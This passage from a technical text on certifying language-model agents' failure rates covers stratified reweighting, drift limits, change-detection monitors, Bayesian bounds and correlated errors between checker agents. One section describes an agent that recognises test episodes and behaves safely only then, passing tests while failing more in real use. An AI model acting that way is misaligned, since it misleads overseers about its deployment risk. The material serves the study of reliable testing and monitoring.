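A tester who knows the deployment mix of tasks can correct for a different test mix by stratified sampling. The tester divides tasks into classes, measures the failure rate in each, and averages the rates, weighted by deployment share. This is equivalent to weighting each failure by its class's deployment share divided by its test share. If 10% of test tasks and 50% of deployment tasks are hard, each failure on a hard task counts five times and each failure on an easy task about 0.56 times.

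This correction requires that every deployment task belong to a class the tester has sampled, and that each class have the same failure probability in testing and in use. The second condition is harder to ensure. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. If testers and users format their prompts differently, weighting by task type does not correct for that difference.

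The deployment shares are uncertain too. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) sorts language-model agents' inputs by features that predict difficulty, such as task type and the availability of evidence, and estimates the shares from a usage log, which leaves much uncertainty if the log is short. If 10 of 100 logged requests are hard, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the share of hard requests is about 16.4%. At that share, the agent in the example would fail in about 1.6% of episodes instead of 1%.

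The mix of tasks may also depend on the agent. Users who find an agent reliable may give it harder tasks, and attackers may concentrate on the tasks it handles worst. Each task's share of past usage would then be a poor weight for estimating future safety. He and colleagues separate conditions that hardly depend on the system, such as the weather around a self-driving car, from conditions that depend strongly on it, and suggest assuming reasonable worst cases for the latter.

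### How weights change the number of episodes

Large weights make an estimate less precise because a few outcomes determine most of it. In the half-and-half deployment, hard tasks contribute almost all the variance, but only a tenth of the test episodes use them. The reweighted estimate needs about 4.9 times as many episodes to be as precise as an estimate from a test with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks.

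The weights also increase the number of episodes that Hoeffding's inequality requires. If the numbers of easy and hard tasks are fixed, the requirement is multiplied by the average squared weight, 0.1 × 5² + 0.9 × 0.56², or about 2.8. The 18,445 episodes for a margin of one percentage point become about 51,200. If the tester instead draws each task at random and uses only the fact that a weighted outcome lies between 0 and 5, the requirement is multiplied by 25, to about 461,000.

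Well-chosen weights can reduce the number of episodes needed. Zhao describes importance sampling, in which the tester runs failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and gives each one less weight. Suppose 10% of deployment tasks are hard, but the tester runs equal numbers of hard and easy tasks. The variance of the weighted estimate is then about a third of what it would be if the tester drew tasks in their deployment proportions.

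When no episode fails, weighting the failures gives an estimate of zero, so the tester needs a different bound. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) derive one for nuclear protection systems in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. Suppose class k has n_k test episodes, failure probability q_k and deployment share w_k.

1. Since 1 − q is at most exp(−q), the probability of a clean run is at most exp(−S), where S is the sum of n_k × q_k over all classes.
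2. If S exceeds ln(1/delta), a clean run therefore has a probability below delta.
3. The deployment failure probability is the sum of w_k × q_k. This is at most S times the largest ratio w_k/n_k.
4. A clean run thus supports, with confidence 1 − delta, the limit ln(1/delta) × the largest w_k/n_k.

When the two mixes match, the limit is the usual one of about 3/n. Otherwise, that limit is multiplied by the largest ratio of deployment share to test share. In the example that ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5, so 300 episodes without a failure give a limit of 5% for the half-and-half deployment. Those episodes include 30 hard tasks, and the tester can keep them all and lower the limit to 1% if another 120 hard tasks produce no failures.

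The same reasoning works with dependent episodes if the tester fixes the order of the classes in advance and defines q_k as the average of p_i over the episodes in class k. The certificate then applies to the agent's conditional failure probabilities during the test, weighted by the deployment mix.

A class of demands that is rare in testing can largely determine the limit if it is more common in deployment. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes, with only six tests in the smallest class. The 95% upper limit on the failure probability is 0.1% if deployment has the same mix of classes as the test. If the smallest class makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, the limit rises to 4.0% by exact calculation, or 5.1% by the simple formula. Adding 300 failure-free tests in that class lowers the limit to 0.22%. Adding 300 in every class restores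 the original 0.1% for any shift of up to ten percentage points in each class's share.

A tester who does not know the deployment mix can run 299 episodes in each class and require that none fail. If the deployment failure probability exceeds 1%, the failure probability in at least one class must also exceed 1%, and that class would pass less than 5% of the time. The certificate therefore holds for every mix of those classes, including one that an attacker chooses. Testing two classes takes 598 episodes, and testing twenty takes 5,980.

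*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) combines testing with monitoring of the mix of task classes in actual use. When the mix changes, the method updates the limit on risk, and the developer can run more tests to restore the previous level. This handles a change in the users' tasks, but the old results are useful only if the agent's failure probability within each class has stayed the same.

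### A forecast needs a limit on change

An agent might be safe for 10,000 test episodes and fail in every episode afterwards. Every bound on its failure probability during the test would still be true. To forecast even the next episode, the tester has to assume a limit on how quickly the failure probability can rise.

Let eta be the largest possible increase in p_i from one episode to the next. After n test episodes, the argument has three steps.

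1. Episode n + 1 comes one step after episode n, so p_(n+1) is at most p_n + eta. It comes two steps after episode n − 1, so it is also at most p_(n−1) + 2 × eta, and so on back to p_1 + n × eta.
2. Since p_(n+1) is below each of these n limits, it is also below their average.
3. The average of 1, 2, …, n is (n + 1)/2. Hence p_(n+1) is at most the average of p_1 to p_n, plus eta × (n + 1)/2.

The tester does not know the past average, but the Azuma-Hoeffding bound limits it without requiring independence. At one-sided 95% confidence, the next failure probability is therefore at most the observed failure rate plus

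square root of [ln(20)/(2n)] + eta × (n + 1)/2.

The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second grows because older episodes are less informative about the present. The sum is smallest when n is about the cube root of ln(20)/(2 × eta²). For eta = 0.00001, or a thousandth of a percentage point per episode, this gives a window of about 2,500 episodes. The statistical margin is then about 2.5 percentage points and the drift allowance about 1.2. Because these total 3.7 points, even an agent with no observed failures does not qualify for the 1% limit by this method.

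The clean-run bound performs much better. After n clean episodes, it limits the past average to about 3/n, and the best window becomes √(2 ln(20)/eta).

| Largest rise per episode, in percentage points | Best window with Azuma-Hoeffding | Total margin above the observed rate | Best window for a clean run | Limit on the next episode after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 531 | 8.0 points | 245 | 2.4% |
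| 0.001 | 2,465 | 3.7 points | 774 | 0.77% |
| 0.0001 | 11,442 | 1.7 points | 2,448 | 0.24% |

With eta = 0.00001, 366 clean episodes are enough to certify that the next episode fails with probability at most 1%, while 299 are enough to certify the same limit for the past average. After a clean window of 774 episodes, the limit for the next episode starts at 0.77% but rises by 0.001 percentage points with each episode of use, so it passes 1% after about 230 episodes. The tester must choose the window in advance, as with the spacing of blocks.

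The value of eta has to come from knowledge of the system. In the example with easy and hard tasks, moving one percentage point of the mix from easy to hard raises the failure probability by 0.09 percentage points. An eta of 0.00001 allows the hard share to rise from 10% to 50% over 3,600 episodes. A gradual shift in the user population might change the mix more slowly than that, and a usage log could support this assumption.

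Changes in the agent itself are often sudden. A software update or one mistaken note in memory can raise the failure probability from nearly zero to nearly one between two episodes. In the earlier Markov-chain example, the agent's failure probability jumps from 0.1% to 90.1% after a single failure, so the drift bound would require an eta of at least 0.9, which makes it useless for such an agent.

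### Detecting a change after it has happened

Monitoring offers some protection when no one can justify a limit on how much the agent or its tasks will change. After each deployed episode, the monitor updates a statistic and raises an alarm if the statistic crosses a threshold. A false-alarm guarantee limits how often the monitor raises an alarm while nothing has changed. It does not ensure that the monitor will detect a change, since a monitor that never raises an alarm also meets the guarantee.

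The detection delay is the number of episodes between a change and the alarm, during which the agent continues to cause harm. Suppose an agent's failure probability jumps from 0.2% to 2%. The monitor uses Wald's likelihood ratio to compare these two rates, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 10 and each safe episode multiplies it by about 0.982. If the monitor raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 20, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, provided every p_i stays at or below 0.2% until the change. If the jump comes at the start of monitoring, detection takes at least 106 episodes on average, during which the agent fails about twice.

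A later change takes longer to detect. After 1,000 episodes at the original rate, the ratio has typically fallen to about a millionth, and recovering from there raises the average delay to roughly 590 episodes and 12 failures. CUSUM, a method that E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by returning the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Its guarantee is weaker, because the monitor will eventually raise a false alarm. With a threshold of 1,000, the average time before a false alarm is at least 1,000 episodes, and the delay after the jump is roughly 250 episodes, or five failures.

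A monitor can respond faster if each episode provides more data than a single 0 or 1. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2021) monitored the rewards, or numerical scores, that trained agents received at every step. The agents controlled a simulated pendulum, two-dimensional running cheetah and walking humanoid. For each agent, they recorded between 3,000 and 10,000 reference episodes and then changed the environment, for example by increasing gravity or the penalty for movement. They ran each monitor 100 times per scenario.

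Rewards within an episode are strongly correlated, and some steps are much noisier than others. Greenberg and Mannor measure this pattern in the reference episodes and give the noisier steps less weight in their tests. They set the alarm threshold by repeatedly building artificial series from whole episodes drawn from the reference data. This kept the false alarm rate close to the intended 5% per 30 or 50 episodes, depending on the environment.

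The new tests detected an increased penalty for movement in all 100 runs in every environment, usually within a few episodes. Standard tests often missed it. In the pendulum environment, a test of the average reward missed even a tripling of the penalty. When the pendulum was longer, however, rewards fell at some steps but rose slightly at the steps with the most weight, and the simplest new test performed badly. Running several tests in parallel avoided the worst results.

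The study shows that a monitor can detect deterioration quickly, but its conditions made detection easier than it would be for the protected file. The agents were frozen, and the method treats episodes as i.i.d., allowing for dependence only within each one. An agent with memory could make the resampled series misleading. A false-alarm rate of 5% per 50 episodes also gives about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm over 1,000 episodes, if the 50-episode periods are independent. An agent may also keep earning high rewards while it deletes more files.

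*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) uses betting to monitor agents that interact repeatedly and may change their strategies as they learn. The monitor bets against the claim that the agents still follow a benchmark, such as an equilibrium in which no agent could gain by changing only its own strategy. Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

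Detection can take much longer when the deviation is small. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, Gauthier and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected detection time that is roughly proportional to one over the square of the gain from deviating. One experiment uses a two-player game with gains of about 0.033 and a threshold that allows a 20% false-alarm probability. The bound is then about 90,000 rounds, although the actual delay may be much shorter.

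Another test used a simulated soccer game in which an attacker sometimes departs from its prescribed policy and avoids aggressive moves. Halving the frequency of these departures roughly quadrupled the detection time. Detection time followed the same pattern in a predator-prey game, where the monitor was not given this frequency and averaged over several possible values.

These results do not yet cover an agent that behaves well for months and then changes, because the theorems on detection time assume that the deviation is present from the first round and stays the same. In the soccer and predator-prey games, the monitor also needs the prescribed policy's probability of choosing each action. Gauthier and colleagues leave the question of how learning agents respond to detection for future work.

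### Freezing and re-testing each version

Developers can prevent some changes by freezing the agent during testing and deployment, and they can retest it before any update. Zhao recommends tying each reliability claim to a version of the whole service, which includes the model's weights, instructions, search tools, filters and routing rules. The scoring procedure needs its own version number, because a new grader can change the measured failure rate even if the agent stays the same.

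An agent's environment can change even when the agent is frozen. Greenberg and Mannor's agents deteriorated without any change to their policies. Zhao therefore suggests light monitoring between full tests, with a new full test after any material change.

The amount of testing grows with the number of versions. A developer who runs the 299-episode test on every weekly update needs 15,548 failure-free episodes a year. At the speed of the earlier simulation with one language-model agent, each test takes about 37 hours if the episodes run one after another. Even if every version fails in only 0.1% of episodes, about 13 of the 52 versions would fail the test by chance.

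A developer may respond to a failed test by making a small change and testing the result as a new version. Each version with a failure probability just above 1% has almost a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of 14 such versions passes is about 51%. To keep the total probability of a false certificate below 5%, the developer can divide that 5% among the versions, as a sequential test divides it among looks, giving version t a share of 0.05/(t(t + 1)). The first version then needs 368 episodes without a failure to pass, and the tenth needs 766.

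Freezing an agent may also remove the abilities that make it useful. An agent that stores notes for its user changes after every session, and the developer cannot retest it each time. The developer can freeze the weights and instructions and treat the notes as part of the environment, but the test must then include notes like those that accumulate in use.

### When the agent can recognise a test

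Test conditions can differ from real use in ways that would not appear in any list of task types. He et al. warn that simulated tests may seriously understate risk because neither the simulated system nor its surroundings match the real ones. An agent that notices such differences could behave more cautiously during the test. Kaur's example of a model that adopts one strategy for the whole test is an extreme case of this.

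Whether the agent recognises an episode as a test acts like a hidden task class. Suppose the agent recognises 90% of test episodes and never fails in them, but fails in 5% of the episodes it takes for real use. Its failure probability is 0.5% in testing and 5% in deployment. Every bound on the tested episodes remains correct, and the agent will usually pass a test that allows a few failures.

Reweighting would correct the result if the tester could identify the episodes that the agent did not recognise as tests. The agent's outputs may not reveal them, so the tester has to assume a limit on how often the agent recognises a test. If each test episode independently has at least a 10% chance of going unrecognised, certifying a 1% limit for real use takes 2,995 clean episodes. If that chance may be as low as 1%, certification takes 29,956 clean episodes. If the agent recognises every test, no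 number of test episodes is enough.

The drift bound does not help, because the change from testing to deployment can be one large jump. A monitor can detect the jump only after the agent has begun to fail in real use.

Testers can avoid the problem of recognition by examining real sessions after they have ended, because the agent cannot know which ones will be examined. Suppose a developer draws 299 sessions at random from last month's log and finds no failures. If more than 1% of that month's sessions had failed, the chance of drawing no failures would have been below 5%. The sessions do not need to be independent, because the randomness comes from the draw. The log does have to be complete, and the graders must be able to recognise a failure from the record. The certificate covers only last month, and any failures in the log have already affected users.

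## Bayesian assessment with doubt about independence

The procedures so far limit how often a tester draws the wrong conclusion, but they don't give the probability that a particular agent meets the 1% limit. A Bayesian assessment does, but it requires a prior, a probability distribution describing which failure probabilities seemed likely before testing. An assessor who doubts that the episodes are independent can also assign a probability to their not being independent.

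### Updating the prior after each episode

*Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification* (Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke, 2010) uses a beta distribution as the prior. Its density at failure probability p is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), where the assessor chooses the positive numbers a and b. Each failure adds 1 to a and each safe episode adds 1 to b, which gives the updated distribution, called the posterior. With a = b = 1 the prior is uniform, so it treats all failure probabilities between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

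To estimate a probability, Zuliani and colleagues update the prior after every run and centre an interval of fixed width on the posterior mean. They stop once the interval contains a chosen share of the posterior. They used this method on a simulated fuel controller for a petrol engine with random sensor faults, to estimate the probability that the fuel flow does not stay at zero for a full second during a run. With the rarest faults, a margin of one percentage point and a 99% share, they stopped after 227 runs. The posterior mean was 99.56%, or 228/229, which under a uniform prior means that all 227 runs satisfied the property.

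The paper compares this with 211,933 runs for a Chernoff-Hoeffding bound, but the Okamoto formula requires only 26,492, an eighth as many. The method therefore reduces the number of runs by a factor of about 117, not 930.

*Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty* (2017) describes how a tester who only wants to check a limit can stop once enough of the posterior lies on one side of it. For the 1% limit and a uniform prior, the calculation after n episodes without a failure has three steps.

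1. If the failure probability is p, the probability of n clean episodes is (1 − p)^n.
2. The uniform prior gives every p the same weight, so the posterior density is proportional to (1 − p)^n. Scaling it to a total of 1 gives (n + 1) × (1 − p)^n.
3. The posterior probability that p exceeds 1% is the area under this density above 0.01, which is 0.99^(n + 1).

This falls below 5% at n = 298, one episode fewer than the frequentist clean-run test needs. With one failure, the Bayesian tester needs 472 episodes instead of 473.

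Step 1 multiplies the episodes' probabilities of being safe, which assumes that the episodes are independent. Zuliani and colleagues make the same assumption, which is reasonable for their simulator because each run is a separate execution. If an agent carries something over between episodes, step 1 can be wrong under any prior on p.

### Two meanings of 95%

The frequentist guarantee is that at most 5% of agents that violate the limit will pass. The Bayesian guarantee is that, if agents' failure probabilities followed the prior, at most 5% of agents that pass would violate the limit.

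A test's confidence level can be very different from the probability that an agent it certifies meets the limit. Suppose 990 of 1,000 agents fail in just over 1% of episodes and the other ten never fail. A test that requires 299 clean episodes gives 95% confidence in a 1% limit, but it passes about 49 of the bad agents and all ten good ones, so 83% of the certified agents violate the limit. An assessor who knew this mix and used it as the prior would require 751 clean episodes to be 95% sure that an agent meets the limit.

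The Bayesian guarantee depends on the prior. Zuliani and colleagues also offer a test based on the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the outcomes if the agent meets the limit, divided by their probability if it does not, with both probabilities averaged over the prior. Stopping when this ratio exceeds T limits the probability of a false certificate to 1/T, but this error probability is also an average over the prior.

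With a uniform prior and T = 20, the test certifies the 1% limit after only 18 episodes without a failure. The chance of passing, averaged over all failure probabilities above 1%, is 4.4%, because most agents in this range fail very often. But an agent that fails in just over 1% of episodes has an 83% chance of passing, so the test is not sound in the sense that Budde and colleagues require.

The posterior does not depend on the stopping rule, so a Bayesian assessor can check it after every episode. However, the protection against false certification holds only on average over the prior. A tester who starts from a uniform prior and keeps testing after each failure will eventually certify an agent whose failure probability is exactly 1%, as will a tester who keeps recomputing a 95% confidence limit.

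A well-informed prior can reduce the number of runs needed, from 710 to 255 in one of the fuel-controller experiments. However, Zuliani and colleagues had concentrated that prior around the true probability, which a tester would not know.

### Correlated failures in software testing

Software engineers had reasons to doubt independence before language-model agents existed. Bishop's *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (1993) gives evidence that the inputs on which a program fails form contiguous regions. If successive inputs are similar, as sensor readings usually are, a program can run for a long time without failing and then fail repeatedly once its inputs enter such a region. An agent's failures may cluster in the same way when one user sends it a series of similar requests.

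Strigini's *On testing process control software for reliability assessment* (1996) describes other causes of dependence, as summarised in Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). A failure can corrupt the program's internal state and make the next failure more likely, or the program's surroundings can become steadily more demanding. In 2000, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi still complained in *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation* that much of the software reliability literature did not seriously address the issue.

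*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) considers tests in which developers must find and remove the fault after any failure. The tester must then decide how many more clean episodes to require. One option is to treat the repaired program as new and restart the test, which takes 298 clean episodes under the uniform prior.

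Restarting the count after a repair can require too few episodes. If the first episode fails and the repair changes nothing, the tester has one failure on record and needs 472 episodes in total. That leaves 471 more, but restarting requires only 298. If the failure instead comes in episode 250, only 222 more are needed, so restarting is stricter. A tester who cannot verify the repair should require the larger of the two numbers.

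### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only a partial one. The assessor states a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the lowest posterior confidence in the safety claim.

Suppose an assessor is 75% confident, before testing, that an agent's failure probability is at most 0.1%, and has no other view. We assume for now that the episodes are i.i.d. A clean run is less likely for larger p, so the worst prior puts the whole 75% at exactly 0.1%, where a good agent is least likely to pass. It puts the other 25% just above 1%, where a bad agent is most likely to pass. After n clean episodes, the odds that the agent meets the limit are

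(0.75/0.25) × (0.999/0.99)^n.

These odds reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, at n = 204. The assessor needs fewer episodes than with the uniform prior because 75% initial confidence that the agent meets the limit is a strong claim, whereas the uniform prior gives that only a 1% chance.

### A nuclear protection system

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, apply conservative inference to doubt about independence. They use the two-state chain in which failures can cluster, with two unknowns: the long-run failure probability p and the probability r that a failure follows a failure. The probability of n clean runs is

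(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − r) × p/(1 − p))^(n − 1).

If r = p, the outcomes are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. If r = 1, the first outcome repeats forever, so a clean run has probability 1 − p however long it is.

The assessor gives a full prior for p, but for r states only the probability of positive correlation (r above p) and of negative correlation (r below p). The worst joint prior places the probability of positive correlation on systems that violate the limit and have r = 1, because these systems pass long tests most easily. It places the probability of negative correlation on systems that meet the limit and have r = 0.

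The lowest possible confidence is then S/(S + U), where S is the probability that the system meets the limit and passes, and U is the probability that it violates the limit and passes. In a long test, U is close to the assessor's initial doubt about positive correlation. S keeps shrinking as the test gets longer, because even a very reliable system eventually fails if p is above zero.

The example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the United Kingdom. It uses a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, which regulators applied to a hardwired backup. The target for the main, software-based system was one in 1,000. A frequentist test of the stricter target at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 independent demands without a failure.

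Salako and Zhao compare three beta priors, each with a mean of one failure in 10,000 demands, and set both doubts to 5%. The table applies their formula to the prior with a = 1 and b = 10,000.

| Clean demands | Confidence in the target, assuming independence | Lowest confidence with 5% doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | 99.998% | 65% |
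| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 17% |

The two answers differ most when the evidence looks strongest. After 100,000 clean demands, the assessor who assumes independence has about 0.002% doubt left, while the cautious assessor may have as much as 35%. Doubt about negative correlation has almost no effect, since negatively correlated systems are no more likely to produce long clean runs.

Salako and Zhao prove that if the assessor has any doubt about positive correlation and the prior on p is continuous, the lowest confidence tends to zero as clean runs accumulate. Even a good system whose failures are independent is extremely unlikely to produce a sufficiently long series of clean runs, so perfect correlation explains such a series better.

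The fall to zero also depends on the worst-case prior, which allows perfect correlation only in systems that violate the target. If the 5% doubt were spread over good and bad systems in proportion to the prior, confidence would return to about 63% in the long run, which is no better than before testing.

The result changes if the system may have no faults. In their other paper, Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is 70% confident that a protection system is perfect. Clean runs never reduce this assessor's confidence, but a 5% doubt about positive correlation keeps the lowest confidence below 0.70/(0.70 + 0.05), or about 93%. They do not extend the assumption of possible perfection to self-driving cars, because the software relies on imperfect machine learning. The assumption is no easier to justify for a language-model agent.

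If the assessor rules out a failure probability of exactly zero, a tiny doubt about independence can greatly raise the upper limit on that probability. Suppose the assessor is 70% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 100,000, and then sees 100,000 clean runs. If the assessor assumes the runs are independent, the 99% upper limit is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor allows about a 0.3% chance that they are positively correlated, the limit rises to 10%, about 2,000 times as high.

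A few failures in testing can help the assessment, because a system whose results are perfectly correlated cannot both pass and fail. Salako and Zhao find that after some failures, confidence can approach 100% as further clean runs accumulate, provided the initial doubts are not too large. But each failure greatly increases the number of clean runs required, as Littlewood and Wright also found. For an agent, a failure shows only that nothing in the tests hides every failure. A test that catches some accidental deletions may still miss deletions that the agent makes only in real use.

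The model also assumes that the correlation is constant. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that the model cannot represent software updates or demands that become harder at certain times, both of which are common for agents.

### A doubt that clean runs cannot remove

Suppose the test environment may have a fault that silently blocks every deletion, so that even an unsafe agent passes every test. Before testing, the assessor assigns a 2% probability that this fault is present and the agent violates the 1% limit, a 20% probability that the agent fails independently in just over 1% of episodes, and a 78% probability that the agent is good.

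In the 2% case, the agent is certain to pass, so by Bayes' theorem the posterior probability of this case after a clean run is 0.02 divided by the overall probability of a clean run. That overall probability is at most 1, so the posterior probability is at least 2%.

The table shows the total probability that the agent violates the limit. The last column leaves out the hidden fault and rescales the other two probabilities.

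| Clean episodes | Good agent never fails | Good agent fails in 0.1% of episodes | Good agent never fails, hidden fault ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 22% | 20% |
| 100 | 11% | 12% | 8.6% |
| 299 | 3.7% | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 6.5% | 0.001% |
| 5,000 | 2.5% | 79% | almost 0% |

The first thousand episodes eliminate almost all the doubt about an agent that fails independently, but none of the doubt about the hidden fault. If the good agent never fails, the total doubt settles at 0.02/(0.02 + 0.78), or 2.5%. If the good agent occasionally fails, it would probably have failed at least once in 5,000 episodes, so a clean run of that length is evidence for the hidden fault. In either case, the assessor can reach 95% confidence after 299 episodes but can never reach 99%.

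Other evidence can reduce the doubt. Salako and Zhao list several possible reasons for seeing no failures, which an assessor should rule out. These include test cases that are too easy, a generator that never produces the dangerous inputs, and a grader that misses failures. Suppose an inspection detects the blocking fault 90% of the time when it is present and never raises a false alarm. If the inspection finds nothing, the probability of the fault falls from 2% to about 0.2%; no number of clean episodes could lower it that far.

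### Is the prior arbitrary?

Nobody can measure the 2% doubt, so one assessor might choose 0.2% and another 10%. Clean runs cannot settle the disagreement, because they will not reduce either assessor's doubt below its starting value. A developer could therefore object that the final confidence depends mostly on the assessor's temperament.

Salako and Zhao reply that nobody can know that any statistical model is correct, including one that assumes independent runs. If the assessor sets both doubts to zero, their bound becomes the ordinary Bayesian result. An assessor who assumes independence has therefore also chosen a level of doubt, 0%, which is harder to defend than 0.2% because no evidence could raise it. Salako and Zhao recommend varying the doubt to see how much the conclusion changes.

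The reply is persuasive, but it does not justify choosing 2% over any other positive number. In practice, the assessor may need to defend only an upper limit. A claim of 95% confidence requires the initial probability of the hidden fault to be below 5%, and a claim of 99% requires it to be below 1%. If the assessor cannot justify such a limit, more clean episodes will not support the claim.

A frequentist tester can avoid the prior by certifying only the average p_i over the tested episodes, because that certificate holds despite the hidden fault. But predicting behaviour in deployment from it requires the transport assumption, which amounts to giving the fault zero probability.

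## From a bound per episode to a bound on a deployment

An agent that meets the 1% limit can still be almost certain to delete a protected file eventually. If its episodes are independent and each fails with probability 1%, the chance of at least one deletion is 63% over 100 episodes and more than 99.9% over 1,000. Anyone who deploys the agent therefore needs to derive a bound for the whole deployment from the bound per episode.

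### The probability of at least one failure

Let B be the number of episodes in the deployment and p the failure probability of each. If the episodes are independent, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^B. Without independence, it is at most B × p, by the union bound (Boole's inequality). The bound holds because the number of failures is at least 1 whenever any episode fails, so the probability of any failure cannot exceed the expected number of failures. However the episodes depend on each other, the expected number is the sum of their failure probabilities, B × p.

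For p = 0.01% and B = 1,000, the two formulas give 9.5% and 10%. They are close because two failures in one deployment are rare when B × p is small and the episodes are independent. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any failure in 1,000 episodes is at most 1%, a tester needs 298,073 test episodes without a failure under the first formula and 299,572 under the union bound. Assuming independence in deployment therefore reduces the required testing by only half a percent.

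The union bound can be much too high when failures cluster. Suppose each deployment runs 1,000 episodes. One deployment in 10,000 has a faulty configuration file that makes every episode fail, and no other deployment ever fails. Each episode then has a 0.01% probability of failing, and the probability that a deployment has at least one failure is also 0.01%. The expected number of failures per deployment is 0.1, the same as for independent episodes with the same failure probability.

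*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures in use by multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability, and lists independence among its assumptions. The formula for the expected number holds even without independence, but dependence can change how much the actual number varies around it. An operator who could recover from one deletion but not from a thousand also has to consider that variation.

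The two formulas also require different certificates. If the conditional failure probability is at most p after every possible history, the chance of a deployment without failures is at least (1 − p)^B, even if the episodes are dependent. The proof removes one episode at a time, starting with the last, as in the Azuma-Hoeffding argument. A cap on the average p_i supports only the union bound. For example, an agent with an average failure probability of 0.01% over 1,000 episodes could have a 10% chance of failing in the first episode and no chance of failing afterwards. Its chance of any failure would be 10%, which equals the union bound.

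### Two agents that miss the same errors

Developers often add a second agent to check the first. Suppose each misses 1% of dangerous commands. If their errors are independent, both miss a given dangerous command with probability 0.01%. If they miss exactly the same commands, that probability is 1%, and the second agent adds no protection.

The Fréchet bounds give the full range. For two events with probabilities a and b, the probability that both occur lies between

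max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b).

The upper bound holds because the probability that both events occur cannot exceed the probability of either one. The lower bound holds because the probability that at least one occurs, which is a + b minus the probability that both occur, cannot exceed 1. Some joint distribution reaches each bound, so narrowing the range requires more information than a and b.

Over 1,000 dangerous commands, independent agents would let 0.1 through on average, while agents that always miss the same commands would let 10 through. Independence hardly changes the probability of at least one failure in many episodes, but here it changes the expected number of missed commands by a factor of 100. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two agents' errors raises the probability that both miss a command to 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent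 agents.

### How often two copies of a model fail together

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, a preprint by three independent researchers, measures this kind of dependence in an experiment with 18,000 missions. In each mission, one agent hands its work to a second, and fixed code checks whether each met its requirements. The missions are retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or screening a customer against a watchlist. The first agent always runs mistral-small-24b. The second runs the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller model from the same vendor in another 6,000, and another vendor's model in the rest. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the results.

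| Second agent's model | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, observed | Both fail, as a share of missions with any failure | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 14.6% | 36.3% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Same vendor, smaller model | 19.9% | 38.2% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different vendor | 14.0% | 33.1% | 79.4% | 107 |

When both agents ran the same model, the second failed 92% of the missions that the first failed. Using different models weakened this association, both here and in two smaller experiments that arranged the agents differently. The agents in those smaller experiments did not see each other's work, so errors passed from one agent to the next cannot explain the whole effect.

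Changing the vendor as well had no consistent effect. The share of joint failures is higher for the different vendor than for the same one, but only because the smaller model failed in 51% of its missions, often when the first agent succeeded. The odds ratio, which is less sensitive to such differences, is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the same odds when the first has succeeded. The odds ratios for the two substitute models do not differ significantly. The researchers chose to emphasise this measure after seeing the data, but the association is also strongest for two copies of one model on the measure they had registered.

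The experiment gives little guidance on choosing vendors, because it tried only one substitute model from each and the smaller model is also less capable. Part of the association in every row may arise because some missions are harder than others. The protection would still be lost in that case, because a second agent that fails on the same hard missions does not help with them.

The failure rates are also far above 1%. A supplementary test used the much stronger Grok 4.5 as the first agent, and it failed in 33 of 1,901 missions. The second agent failed in the same 33 missions and in 80 others. If the failures were independent, we would expect about two joint failures. The second agent worked from the first one's output, so a bad handoff may have caused many of the joint failures.

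Other studies find shared errors between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and found that more accurate models agree more often. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) gives an example of how copies of a model come to share an error. Models playing the card game Hanabi had to judge what a teammate would do after receiving no hint, and most samples chose the convention that the instructions listed first.

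### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

A tester might measure how strongly each pair of agents is correlated and calculate the risk for a larger group from that. But pairwise correlations do not determine how often the whole group fails. Suppose many agents vote on whether a command is safe. Each agent is wrong 10% of the time, and any two agents' errors have correlation 0.2. At least two situations fit these numbers:

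- About 36% of commands are hard. Each agent independently misjudges a hard command with probability 28% and never misjudges an easy one. With enough agents, the majority is almost always right.
- About 2.2% of commands fool every agent. Each agent independently misjudges any other command with probability 8%. The majority is wrong on at least 2.2% of commands, however many agents vote.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proves the general result for agents that share an error rate on each task and err independently given that rate. As the number of agents grows, the probability that the majority fails approaches the probability that the shared rate exceeds one half, plus half the probability that it equals one half.

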